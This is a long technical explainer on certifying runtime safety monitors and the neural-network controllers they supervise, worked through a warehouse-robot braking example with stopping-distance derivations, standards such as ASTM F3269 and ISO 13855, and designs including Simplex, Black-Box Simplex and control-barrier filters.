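# Certifying runtime safety monitors and the learned controllers they watch, separately or together

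## What a monitored learned controller is and what certifying it means

A runtime safety monitor watches a machine while it works and intervenes when the machine comes too close to danger. A learned controller is control software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than a written design. Engineers now often pair them in robots, vehicles and aircraft, because the monitor is small enough to check thoroughly and the network is not. Aerospace engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. It is attractive because an assessor might approve the monitor once and then examine the network much less closely. Whether that works depends on how the two were built.

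### A warehouse robot with a brake

Suppose a robot carries goods through a warehouse where people also work. Its learned controller is a neural network that takes in camera images and chooses the robot's speed and direction many times a second. Its monitor consists of a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest person or object, and a short program, which compares that distance with a fixed number called the trigger threshold. When the distance falls below the threshold, a switch disconnects the network from the motors and connects the fallback controller, which in this example only brakes the robot to a standstill.

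Some monitors leave the network more control. A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with a safe one, usually the nearest. If the network commands 2 metres per second and the highest safe speed is 0.8, the robot drives at 0.8 and continues its task.

How early the monitor has to brake depends on the robot's speed, the monitor's reaction time and the strength of the brakes. Say the robot's top speed is 2 metres per second, the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. From a speed of v, the robot then travels 0.2v + v²/4 metres before it stops, which is 1.4 metres at full speed. A robot moving at full speed 1 metre from a person hasn't hit anyone yet, but it can no longer stop in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a car two feet from a wall at 100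 miles per hour. The states from which the fallback can still keep everyone safe form the recoverable set, and the monitor has to act before the robot leaves it. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, they cover 1.8 metres in the 1.2 seconds the robot needs to stop from full speed, so the safe distance increases to 3.2 metres.

The closest published match to this robot is the simulated car used in the experiments in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022). One neural network turns sensor input into steering and pedal commands, and a separate monitor with its own laser sensor triggers emergency braking. The paper measures demands and coverage, which matter for any such system. A demand is a situation that would end in an accident if the monitor did not intervene, and coverage is the share of demands in which the monitor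 prevents the accident. If the warehouse network, left alone, would have hit someone 200 times in simulation and the monitor prevents 190 of those collisions, its coverage is 95 per cent. In the other ten, the scanner may have missed the person or detected them too late for the brakes to prevent the collision.

A false alarm is an unnecessary intervention. It wastes time and can be dangerous. Terrosi and his co-authors mention cars that are hit from behind after braking hard. False alarms can also lead users to disable the monitor. The US Air Force's F-16s carry Auto GCAS, a system that takes over and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to fly into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The threshold therefore has to be high enough to protect people but low enough that users will tolerate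 the robot or aircraft.

### From Simplex to runtime assurance

This arrangement predates its use with neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an early form, the Simplex architecture, for factories and defence systems whose owners were afraid to upgrade their software. In one of the paper's anecdotes, a research department demonstrates a better production process in a pilot plant, but the line manager refuses to install it because the last change to the control program stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The usual safeguard, several identical computers that vote, does not help here. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect because the rest outvote them, while upgrading the majority makes the system fail if the new version has a bug.

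Simplex instead puts a simple, trusted controller beside a more complex one. Sha explains the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A programmer has a slow sorting routine that she has proved correct and a fast one that she cannot prove correct. She runs the fast one and checks that the result is in order, which is easy, while a guard stops the routine from adding, altering or losing items. If the result is wrong or late, she uses the slow routine, so the final output is correct however bad the fast one is. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. In normal flight, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller could handle.

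Aerospace took up the idea under the name of runtime assurance. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) credits the original concept to Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin and reports that it was circulating as early as 2002. Auto GCAS, in which the human pilot is the unverified controller, went into service on the F-16 in autumn 2014. In May 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a tight turn, levelling the wings and pulling up less than 3,000 feet above the Arizona desert. The standards body ASTM published a first runtime assurance standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* reports that NASA has also issued guidelines, and describes Simplex as an emerging way to bring machine learning and other unverified software into aircraft.

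The names for these components vary between sources. The learned controller may be called the advanced controller, the primary controller or, in F3269, the complex function. The fallback may be called the backup controller, the recovery function or, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the verified safe controller.

### What an assessor has to be convinced of

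Verification, validation and certification are easily confused terms for the work of showing that a machine is safe. Verification is checking whether the machine meets its requirements, and validation is checking whether those requirements are the right ones. Braking tests can verify the requirement "stop within 1.4 metres of the trigger", but they don't show whether a scanner that sweeps one horizontal plane at knee height will detect a worker lying on the floor, which is a question for validation. Hobbs and colleagues define certification as determining whether a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards for systems of its class. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, use the word more broadly, for a judgement that need not involve an outside authority.

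A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) contrasts safety cases with certification to a fixed standard, such as DO-178B for aviation software. Rushby writes that fixed standards work well in conservative fields, where each new edition can incorporate lessons from earlier systems, but are likely to work less well where technology advances faster than experience with it. Learned control is plainly such a field, so much of the approval of a monitored robot will depend on a safety case.

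Standards also grade components by integrity level, and they require more rigorous development when a failure would have worse consequences. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that, under the F3269 standard, a monitor needs the level that the function it guards would otherwise have needed. A monitor over a function of the highest aviation level, A, must therefore reach level A itself. The controller it watches can then be of a lower grade, much as in Sha's example of a level A autopilot that takes its steering commands from a guidance system certified only to level C.

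### Why a trained network resists the usual route

In conventional software certification, engineers write requirements, derive a design from them, write code that implements the design, and show at each step that nothing was lost or added. A trained network breaks this chain at the design step. The warehouse robot may have learned to slow down near people, but no engineer wrote that behaviour into its millions of weights, and no reviewer can point to it there. Delseny and colleagues, a group drawn largely from aircraft, car and railway companies, trace the problem to two features of machine learning: data determine the behaviour instead of written instructions, and the learning process is inherently random. Their seven main challenges for certification include specifiability and verifiability. Specifiability is a problem because teams tend to use learning for tasks they cannot write down,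 such as recognising a person in a camera image, for which nobody has a complete specification.

The network also keeps changing. Established practice is to change a safety-critical system as little as possible and to record every change, so that an assessor can work out what to check again. Terrosi and his co-authors contrast this with machine learning, where developers regard additional training as routine and keep no record of changes that could support verification. Makers of automated vehicles collect data from their fleets and use them to train the learned driver further. After a night of such training, every weight in the warehouse network may be slightly different, and the change log could accurately record only that the network was trained on more data.

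Testing needs no insight into the network, but it can't practically get round both problems because the required accident rates are too low. In commercial aviation, "extremely improbable" describes events with a probability of about one in a billion flight hours. To show a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence, a test fleet would have to fly about three billion hours without a single event, which would take a thousand aircraft flying continuously some 340 years. If the warehouse's owner will accept one serious injury in ten million robot-hours, the demonstration takes 30 million hours without one. That is nearly three and a half years of continuous driving by a thousand robots, which is still too long. The network would also have to stay unchanged throughout. Once the team retrains it, the hours already driven are evidence about a different controller, and they count towards the new one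 only if someone can argue that it is no worse.

### What separate approval would bring, and what stands in its way

A monitor avoids this problem if it can be approved without reference to the network. Clark and colleagues hoped to shift the burden of analysis and testing from the complex software to the mechanism that bounds it, and to build that mechanism in a general form that engineers could verify once and reuse. Hobbs and colleagues similarly claim that verifying the safety mechanism does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and need not be repeated when the controller changes. They add that this does not replace the need for some confidence in the controller. This independence is most of the appeal for learned controllers, which can change faster than anyone can recertify a whole robot. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) call it the promise of separation in *Generator-Independent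 Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had precisely stated the conditions under which it holds. Their conditions include that the fallback has its own safety certificate and that the controller can reach the motors only through the monitor.

Canadian nuclear regulators have long required a power plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* cites this requirement as an example of avoiding complexity instead of trying to master it.

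Certifying the two separately would also reduce the testing needed. Suppose the warehouse network creates a demand once in 1,000 hours and the monitor fails in one demand out of 10,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one accident in ten million hours, which is the owner's target. A few thousand hours of driving would give a fair estimate of the demand rate, and about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would support the monitor's failure rate. This is much less testing than 30 million hours on the warehouse floor. If the network changed, the team would only have to estimate its demand rate again.

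Terrosi and his co-authors set out this calculation and then call it illusory, because coverage depends on which demands the controller produces. With a threshold of 3.2 metres, for example, the warehouse robot stops whenever somebody walks towards it, so the engineers look at how the network drives. They find that it slows to 1 metre per second near people, a speed at which 1.5 metres is enough even against a person walking towards it, and they set the threshold at 2 metres. The choice is sensible, but it depends on how this particular network drives. (The robot failure monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) keeps resetting its alarm threshold from the controller's own successful runs.) Then the team trains the network further with the monitor switched on and a penalty for every stop. The network may learn that it can pass people at 2.1 metres and full speed without a penalty,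 and when one of them steps into its path the brake comes too late. The coverage that the team measured earlier no longer applies, because the network has since been trained around the threshold that was tuned to it. Coverage can fall even when the controller improves. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm until its success rate rose from 66.8 per cent untrained to 97.0 per cent. They left the monitor, an image model that judges whether the task succeeded, unchanged. The share of remaining failures of one common type that it missed rose from 31.1 to 50.0 per cent, although missed failures of that type fell from 5.0 to 0.9 per cent of all runs.

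## Writing the monitor's specification

The 2-metre threshold failed because the engineers had derived it from the way one particular network drove. They could instead derive it from the brakes, the sensors and people's walking speed, none of which changes when the team retrains the network. To do this, they first list the hazards and express each one as a condition on quantities the robot can measure. They then work out the recoverable set for the chosen fallback and place the trigger threshold inside it, with room for delay and sensor error.

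### Hazards as measurable conditions

A list for the warehouse robot might include hitting a person, driving off the edge of the loading dock and shedding the load in a hard stop. Each entry needs a definition that a program can check. "Never hit a person" is not precise enough, because it doesn't settle whether somebody walking into a stationary robot counts as a hit. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes several definitions and proves for each that a suitable avoidance rule satisfies it. Under passive safety, the robot may not touch anything while it is moving, but a person may walk into it once it stops. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave others enough room to brake. Passive orientation safety limits the robot's responsibility to the area its sensors cover, and relies on others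 not to run into it from behind.

Passive safety is easy to express: whenever the robot is moving, its distance to the nearest person must be above zero. "Person" is harder to specify, because a laser scanner returns distances and cannot tell a worker from a pallet. The simplest monitor therefore treats every object as a person who might start walking, which would make the robot brake constantly for the shelves in a narrow aisle. The engineers can let the monitor ignore points that match a stored map of the shelves, but an error in the map could then hide a person, so the map needs the same scrutiny as the monitor.

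### The recoverable set and the stopping distance

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of states recoverable for a given fallback if the set contains no accident and the fallback, started anywhere in the set, keeps the robot inside it. The monitor lets the network act only if the next state also lies in the set.

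The safety proof is short. The robot starts inside the set. At each step, either the network acts after the monitor has checked that the next state is inside the set, or the fallback acts and keeps the robot inside by definition. The robot never leaves the set and therefore never has the accident. The proof makes no assumptions about the network's commands, so the guarantee is controller-independent, meaning it holds for any network, retrained or not.

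Many published designs switch later than this. They simulate the untrusted controller's next moves and intervene only if the simulation ends in an accident. Miller and colleagues show why that can fail, using a system with three states: a start, an in-between state, and a crash. A monitor that only checks whether the next move is a crash will allow the move to the in-between state, from which both controllers lead to the crash. Simulating further ahead doesn't solve the problem, because a crash may become unavoidable more moves in advance than the monitor simulates.

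Suppose this robot's motor drive now limits it to v = 1.5 metres per second and its brakes slow it by at least a = 2 metres per second every second. People approach at up to v_h = 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed in the machinery standard ISO 13855. Once the brakes act, the robot needs v/a = 0.75 seconds to stop and covers v²/(2a) = 0.56 metres. In that time the person covers v_h × v/a = 1.20 metres. The robot is in the recoverable set when the gap between them exceeds the sum of these distances, 1.76 metres.

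The threshold has to lie further out. Between the moment when the person crosses it and the moment when the brakes act, t = 0.2 seconds pass, and the two approach each other by another (v + v_h)t = 0.62 metres. The scanner may also report a distance that is too long by up to e = 0.1 metres. Together this gives

d = v_h(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a) + e = 1.52 + 0.30 + 0.56 + 0.10 = 2.48 metres.

Every input must be a worst-case value. If a wet floor reduces the braking from 2 to 1.5, d rises to 3.07 metres. If somebody jogs towards the robot at 3 metres per second, d rises to 3.81 metres. The reaction time must include the interval between two scans, because a person may cross the threshold just after a scan. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* includes this interval in its switching conditions. In its example of one drone following another, trying to prove safety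 revealed an upper limit on the interval, which the specification then had to include.

The recoverable set depends on the fallback. In another example from the same framework, a drone avoids an oncoming one by moving sideways instead of braking. Let D be the required separation, A the sideways acceleration, V the top speed of each aircraft and τ the interval between checks. The drone must begin its manoeuvre while the two are more than D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)) apart, where the square root is the time it needs to move sideways by D. With D = 20 metres, A = 2.5 metres per second squared, V = 15 metres per second and a check every half second, that distance is 155 metres. Adding fallbacks can enlarge the recoverable set. The F-16 climbs so well that a single escape, a wings-level pull-up, is enough. Light aircraft climb poorly but turn tightly, so the design in FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision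 Avoidance System* adds climbing turns to the left and right, and the monitor must choose among the three.

Keeping to the recoverable set can be stricter than necessary. Miller and colleagues change one move in their three-state example so that the untrusted controller returns from the in-between state to the start. The monitor would then never need to intervene, yet the rule still forbids the untrusted controller's first move. A designer who allows that move gains performance but replaces the controller-independent guarantee with a controller-specific one, which holds only if the controller turns back in time, and the network might no longer do so after its next round of training.

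### Checking the distance against a proof and the standards

Mitsch and colleagues verified a more general version of this distance with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Their robot may still be accelerating, at up to A, during the reaction time. In the notation used above, the required distance is

v²/(2a) + v_h·v/a + (A/a + 1)(At²/2 + t(v + v_h)).

When A = 0, this is the warehouse formula without e. Their version for uncertain positions adds a term that serves the same purpose as e.

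The acceleration term matters once the threshold varies with speed. A fixed threshold of 2.48 metres is enough for a robot that can never exceed 1.5 metres per second, but it also stops a robot passing somebody at 0.5 metres per second, for which the simple formula gives only 0.98 metres. Engineers will therefore want the threshold to follow the measured speed. The network could then be speeding the robot up just as a person crosses the threshold. If the robot can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, the safe distance at 0.5 metres per second rises from 0.98 to 1.22 metres. An engineer who leaves out the term assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the network never speeds the robot up near people.

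The published theorem measures distance as the larger of the two coordinate differences, which for a person standing diagonally ahead can be as little as 71 per cent of the straight-line distance. A monitor that compares straight-line distances would therefore need a threshold up to 41 per cent larger for the theorem to cover it without modification. The direct argument above does not require the larger threshold, but the engineers have to prove it themselves.

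Standards for industrial robots use a similar sum in a method called speed and separation monitoring. The method was in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, whose content has moved into ISO 10218-2:2025, according to IBF Solutions. The protective distance in the older specification includes the person's travel while the robot reacts and stops, the robot's travel during its reaction time, its braking distance, and allowances for position errors. Each of these has a counterpart in d, but d lacks the specification's intrusion distance, which is how far a part of the body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The omission matters little for a low robot that could only strike somebody's shins, but for one that carries a wide load at chest height, the engineers may have to add most of an arm's length to the 2.48 metres.

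They also have to find out which standard applies to their robot and take the exact terms from its current text. According to ISO (2025), the scope of 10218-2 excludes publicly accessible places. Driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4.

### Conditions with a time limit

Some requirements concern time as well as distance. After the monitor triggers, the robot should be at a standstill within t + v/a = 0.95 seconds. If it isn't, the brakes have probably failed, and a second, spring-loaded brake should engage. Temporal logic is a notation for statements of this kind. It extends ordinary logic with operators such as □, "always", and ◇[0, 0.95], "at some moment within the next 0.95 seconds". The requirement then reads

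□(distance < 2.48 → ◇[0, 0.95] speed = 0).

This formula refers to the future, which a monitor cannot observe, but an equivalent check uses only the past. A timer starts when the distance falls below 2.48 metres while the robot is still moving, and resets when the speed reaches zero. The monitor only has to store the timer's value, and if that value reaches 0.95 seconds, the robot has violated the requirement.

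Tools can generate such checks from the written requirement. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, uses RTLola, a specification language for monitors, in a system that keeps air taxis away from other traffic. The system relies on ADS-B, a radio signal in which aircraft broadcast their positions. Because a transmitter could send false positions, the aviation standard DO-365 requires a second sensor to confirm them every ten seconds.

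In RTLola, data arrive as streams. One input stream receives the time of each confirmation, an output stream counts how many arrived in the last ten seconds, and a trigger notifies the system when the count is below one. Before the monitor runs, the tool calculates the order of computation and how many past values of each stream the monitor must store, so the engineers know how much memory it needs. The tool then translates the specification into code, with comments that link each part of the code to the part of the specification it implements. Aviation software needs this traceability for certification.

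Engineers can still write a specification in a formal language that doesn't match what they meant. In the published example, RTLola evaluates the count of confirmations only once every ten seconds. If one confirmation arrives after 0.1 seconds and the next after 19.9, each ten-second window contains one, so no alarm is raised even though the position went unconfirmed for almost twenty seconds. Evaluating the same window every second would reduce the longest undetected gap to just under eleven seconds. In the same listing, the check on bearing errors, as printed, raises an alarm when the error is small but not when it is large. A compiler will translate both mistakes as written, so someone has to compare the running check with the original requirement, preferably by feeding it data that should trigger an alarm.

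### The protected operating range

A correct threshold helps only where the scanner can detect hazards and the brakes work. The aviation standard F3269 therefore includes a procedure for deciding where the controller may operate. As Nagarajan and colleagues describe it, the designer first defines the intended operating range in dimensions that suit the system, such as speed, field of view or sensor range. Every operating point in that range needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable fallback, and a fallback that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the designer develops a new one or prohibits operation there. The remaining points make up the protected operating range.

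For the warehouse robot, part of the result might look like this:

| Operating condition | Working monitor? | Working fallback? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisle, dry floor, up to 1.5 m/s | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Shelf corner with 1.5 m of clear view | Only up to 0.88 m/s | Yes | Limit the speed to 0.88 m/s |
| Wet floor near the dock | Yes, with a threshold of 3.07 m | Yes | Use the larger threshold |
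| Raised forks above the scanner's plane | No | Yes | Add a sensor or keep the robot out |
| Ramp where a full load tips under braking | Yes | No | Keep the robot out |

Solving the formula for v with d = 1.5 metres gives the speed limit at the corner. Restricting the controller like this is often a good compromise between full operation and none. Similarly, Torens and colleagues' system allows an aircraft only horizontal avoidance manoeuvres if another aircraft does not report its altitude.

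An exclusion must not rely on the network. If the engineers merely train the network to stay off the ramp, the safety argument again depends on the network's behaviour. They need a separate mechanism, such as a geofence, which compares the robot's position with a map of permitted areas. In one of F3269's worked examples, a German study of unmanned cargo aircraft, the monitor terminates the flight if the aircraft violates its geofence, so that it cannot fly over a populated area.

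Gaps in what the sensors can detect are easy to overlook because the monitor appears to work everywhere else. The F-16's ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, began in the mid-1980s with a radar altimeter, which measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that the altimeter could not detect obstacles ahead. In 1992 the engineers replaced it with a stored terrain map, which the system compares with the aircraft's GPS position and velocity. The map does not include other aircraft, and the Air Force has been developing a separate system to prevent mid-air collisions.

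### Limiting unnecessary interventions

A monitor that never let the robot move would satisfy every safety condition so far. The specification therefore also has to limit unnecessary interventions, and the designers of Auto GCAS ranked that limit above preventing collisions. Griffin and colleagues list three top-level requirements in order of precedence:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
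2. Do not interfere: it must not prevent the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

When two requirements conflict, the higher-priority one prevails. If trying to prevent a collision might harm the aircraft or obstruct the mission, the system becomes inactive.

This order reflects experience with earlier warning systems. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so those systems often sounded when the pilot had the situation under control, and pilots learned to ignore them. An automatic pull-up can wait until the pilot could no longer avoid the ground. The designers therefore looked for a threshold late enough that no pilot would reach it on purpose, but early enough for the pull-up to succeed. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains that they used a pilot-activated version of the recovery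 to develop criteria for what counts as a nuisance. The results suggest that the system still intervenes when needed despite this order. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

The ranking has to change for a learned controller. When Auto GCAS cannot verify its data, it does nothing, and a trained pilot continues to fly. If the warehouse monitor did the same, an unverified network would be driving without supervision. Unlike an F-16, the robot can stop, so a failed scanner should trigger the brakes. For this robot, preventing collisions should rank above not interfering. Doing no harm should still rank first, because a stop can also hurt people.

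The limit on interventions can be tested only if it sets a number and defines an unnecessary intervention. The engineers might allow one unnecessary stop in 100 hours, and call a stop unnecessary if the robot would have stayed at least half a metre from the person without it. They would need simulation to check this, because once the robot has stopped on the warehouse floor, they can't observe what it would have done otherwise.

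Whether the robot meets this limit depends on its network. A network that slows the robot early will seldom trigger the monitor, provided the threshold distance decreases with speed, but one that lets it pass people at full speed, 2.3 metres away, will trigger the monitor every time. The engineers can therefore verify the specification's safety distance without the network, but they need the network to verify the rate of stops. If the robot stops too often, retraining the network to slow down sooner would leave the safety argument intact, though the engineers will be tempted to shorten the safety distance instead.

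False alarms from a noisy scanner are different because the monitor can filter them out itself. Torens and colleagues cite an aerospace guideline, ARP6539, which recommends that a monitor resist nuisance trips and allow for the time it takes to confirm a fault. Suppose the scanner delivers a reading every 0.04 seconds and the monitor waits for three consecutive readings below the threshold instead of one. This adds 0.08 seconds to the reaction time, in which the person and the robot get another 0.25 metres closer, so the threshold has to rise from 2.48 to 2.73 metres. The monitor then raises fewer false alarms from noise but stops the robot more often for people who are further away.

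### Harmful fallbacks and chattering

A warehouse robot can cause a collision by stopping in front of a forklift. Mitsch and colleagues point out that passive safety permits this, and their passive friendly version adds the distance the other vehicle needs to react and brake. For a forklift that drives at 3 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and has a driver who needs one second to react, the addition is 5.25 metres. The total separation distance is about 9 metres, too much for most warehouses. The engineers could keep the robot out of the forklift lanes or give it a fallback that pulls over to the side before it stops.

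A fallback can also do harm if it acts on bad data. If Auto GCAS had wrong data about which way was up, its pull-up could fly the aircraft into the ground. Griffin and colleagues therefore describe separate integrity monitors, which check whether the system's components are working well enough for an automatic recovery to be safe. A similar monitor in the warehouse might check the load's height and weight before the robot brakes at full force.

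Chattering, the rapid switching between controllers, usually results from using one threshold for both directions. For example, the robot brakes when a person comes within 2.48 metres. The person steps back a little, the network speeds the robot up, and the brakes engage again. The NASA framework therefore allows a separate condition for returning control, and its safety proof requires that the original trigger condition has cleared by then. Meeting that requirement does not by itself prevent chattering. In one of the framework's examples, an aircraft may fly freely inside a circle but must turn back when it leaves. The warning ring around the circle is wide enough for the distance flown between two checks plus twice the largest turning radius, so the aircraft provably stays within its airspace. But the untrusted controller regains control as soon as the aircraft re-enters the circle, and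 if it keeps heading outwards, the aircraft could cross the boundary again and again.

The remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for intervening. The warehouse monitor could hand control back only after the robot has stopped and everybody has been at least 3.2 metres away for two seconds. That distance is 0.72 metres more than the one that triggers an intervention, and the difference is several times the scanner's error, so noise alone cannot cause a switch. In a busy aisle, the robot may wait a long time to meet this condition, and the engineers should count that wait when they set the limit on interventions.

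## Choosing a type of monitor by what its guarantee assumes

The braking monitor for the warehouse robot uses measured speeds and distances and a figure for the brakes, but no information about the network. Some other monitors learn when to intervene from one particular controller, or raise an alarm when a controller departs from its past behaviour. Anyone who expects to retrain the network should therefore first check whether a monitor's guarantee is controller-independent or controller-specific. Switching monitors and most safety filters have controller-independent guarantees, provided all the network's commands to the motors pass through them. These guarantees still depend on assumptions about the robot's dynamics, sensors and fallback, and if one of those assumptions is wrong, the guarantee fails for every network.

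### Simplex switching

Simplex applies the recoverable-set rule at every control step. In Hobbs and colleagues' algorithm, a model of the robot predicts the state that the network's command would lead to, and the fallback acts instead if that state is outside the set.

Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second towards a shelf, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and repeats the check every 0.1 seconds. It needs 0.56 metres to stop. With 0.80 metres left, the network commands the same speed again. One step later 0.65 metres would remain, which is enough, so the command passes. At the next check, another step would leave only 0.50 metres, so the brakes act with 0.65 metres left, and the robot stops about 9 centimetres from the shelf.

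The safety proof for this rule is an induction over control steps, and each step relies on the model. If a heavy load reduces the braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.75 metres to stop and hits the shelf at about 0.55 metres per second. Engineers can allow for such errors in the model by giving the monitor a smaller set than the true one. Hobbs and colleagues add that the fallback should bring the robot back into the smaller set if something pushes it out.

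The recoverable set fits into one formula for a braking robot but not for an aircraft among mountains, so the F-16's Auto GCAS simulates its fallback, a pull-up, during the flight and intervenes when the simulated path, with a buffer, meets the terrain. Simulating the fallback is sound, unlike simulating the untrusted controller, as long as the simulation ends in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely. A ground robot can stand still, an aircraft can circle, and a satellite can drift on a closed orbit around its target.

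Simulation is easy to adapt to new surroundings because engineers only have to update the map or the model, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach. A set of safe states computed in advance needs little computing on board, but for systems with many variables, the set may be impossible to compute or may leave out many safe states.

### Black-Box Simplex

Ordinary Simplex usually needs a fallback that somebody has proved safe beforehand. That is manageable for braking in a straight line. It is much harder for a fallback that must steer between pallets and forklifts to the side of the aisle, which might itself need an optimiser or a neural network. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof with a check at run time. In the warehouse, each control step would go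 like this:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. The fallback planner works out a complete plan that begins with this command and ends, for example, with the robot at a standstill beside the aisle.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout and stays safe after its last command, the monitor stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old plan.
4. The robot carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor deletes that command from the plan.

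As long as the plans pass, the robot carries out the network's commands. When one fails, the robot continues with the last plan that passed, and the network regains control as soon as a later plan passes. The safety proof is again by induction. The robot starts with a safe plan, such as standing still. After the robot carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe, and only another safe plan can replace it. The proof doesn't require the network or the planner to be correct. The robot stays safe even if the planner gets stuck in an endless loop, provided the monitor stops waiting after a fixed time and the planner can't crash the monitor's computer.

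A monitor that rejected every plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one, which they call transparency. It guarantees that the network keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a safe way out, the planner always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. The first theorem still holds after the network is retrained, but the conditions of the second may not, in which case the robot would still be safe but might hardly move.

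The paper tests the design in two simulations. In one, robots start on a circle and swap sides. The researchers made both controllers unreliable by cutting short the optimisation that produces their commands. With seven robots, the planner proposed paths that crossed at the eleventh step, and the monitor rejected them and used the stored plan. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected plans ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7.

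The other simulation involves groups of F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. Their fallback is a set of neural networks that compress the lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks suit this task poorly because most analysis of ACAS Xu covers only two aircraft, and its commands assume that an aircraft starts turning at once, whereas an F-16 has to roll first. With three aircraft and the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a separation limit of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and they formed a kind of roundabout that nobody had programmed.

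With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept a separation of 5,342 feet and Black-Box Simplex only 1,600. Black-Box Simplex changed the planned routes much less and let the aircraft fly closer to the limit. A monitor should work this way, but flying closer to the limit makes the model's accuracy more important. The 1,000 feet between the chosen limit and a near collision would have to allow for wind and sensor errors.

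Computing time could also be a problem. On the researchers' laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. A single laptop simulating all fifteen in turn could cover about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, but a plan has to continue until all the aircraft are flying apart. Running out of time would not cause a collision, because the aircraft would keep to their stored plan, but in this study the initial stored plan was to fly in circles forever.

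Miller and colleagues are more cautious about the method. In their comparison of monitors, they mark it as safe only if all safe states also form a recoverable set for the fallback. The proof by Mehmood and colleagues doesn't need this condition, because the monitor accepts only plans that are permanently safe. An assessor should therefore check most carefully how the monitor decides that the end of a plan is permanently safe, since stopping in a forklift lane, for example, may not be.

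### Control-barrier filters

Simplex either passes the network's command or discards it. Hobbs and colleagues note that such abrupt switching can wear out actuators and make a car uncomfortable for its passengers. A control-barrier filter instead changes the command only as far as necessary. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In the simplest case, h is the distance to a fixed obstacle minus the clearance the robot has to keep. The filter then enforces

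dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin h changes and γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only slowly when little of it is left, and when h is zero it may not shrink at all.

Let h = 0.8 metres and γ = 1 per second. A robot that drives straight at the obstacle with speed v loses v metres of margin every second, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ 0.8. If the network outputs 1.5 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 0.8. A second later, the margin has fallen to 0.29 metres and the speed limit to 0.29 metres per second. In theory, the robot keeps approaching the edge but never crosses it.

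When the command has several components, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step. Among all commands that the motors can carry out and that satisfy the condition, it picks the u that minimises

‖u − u_requested‖².

If the network outputs a command of 1.5 metres per second forwards and 0.5 sideways, the result is 0.8 forwards and 0.5 sideways, so the robot still moves past the obstacle. The network's command sets the target of the optimisation but doesn't affect the constraints, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the controller.

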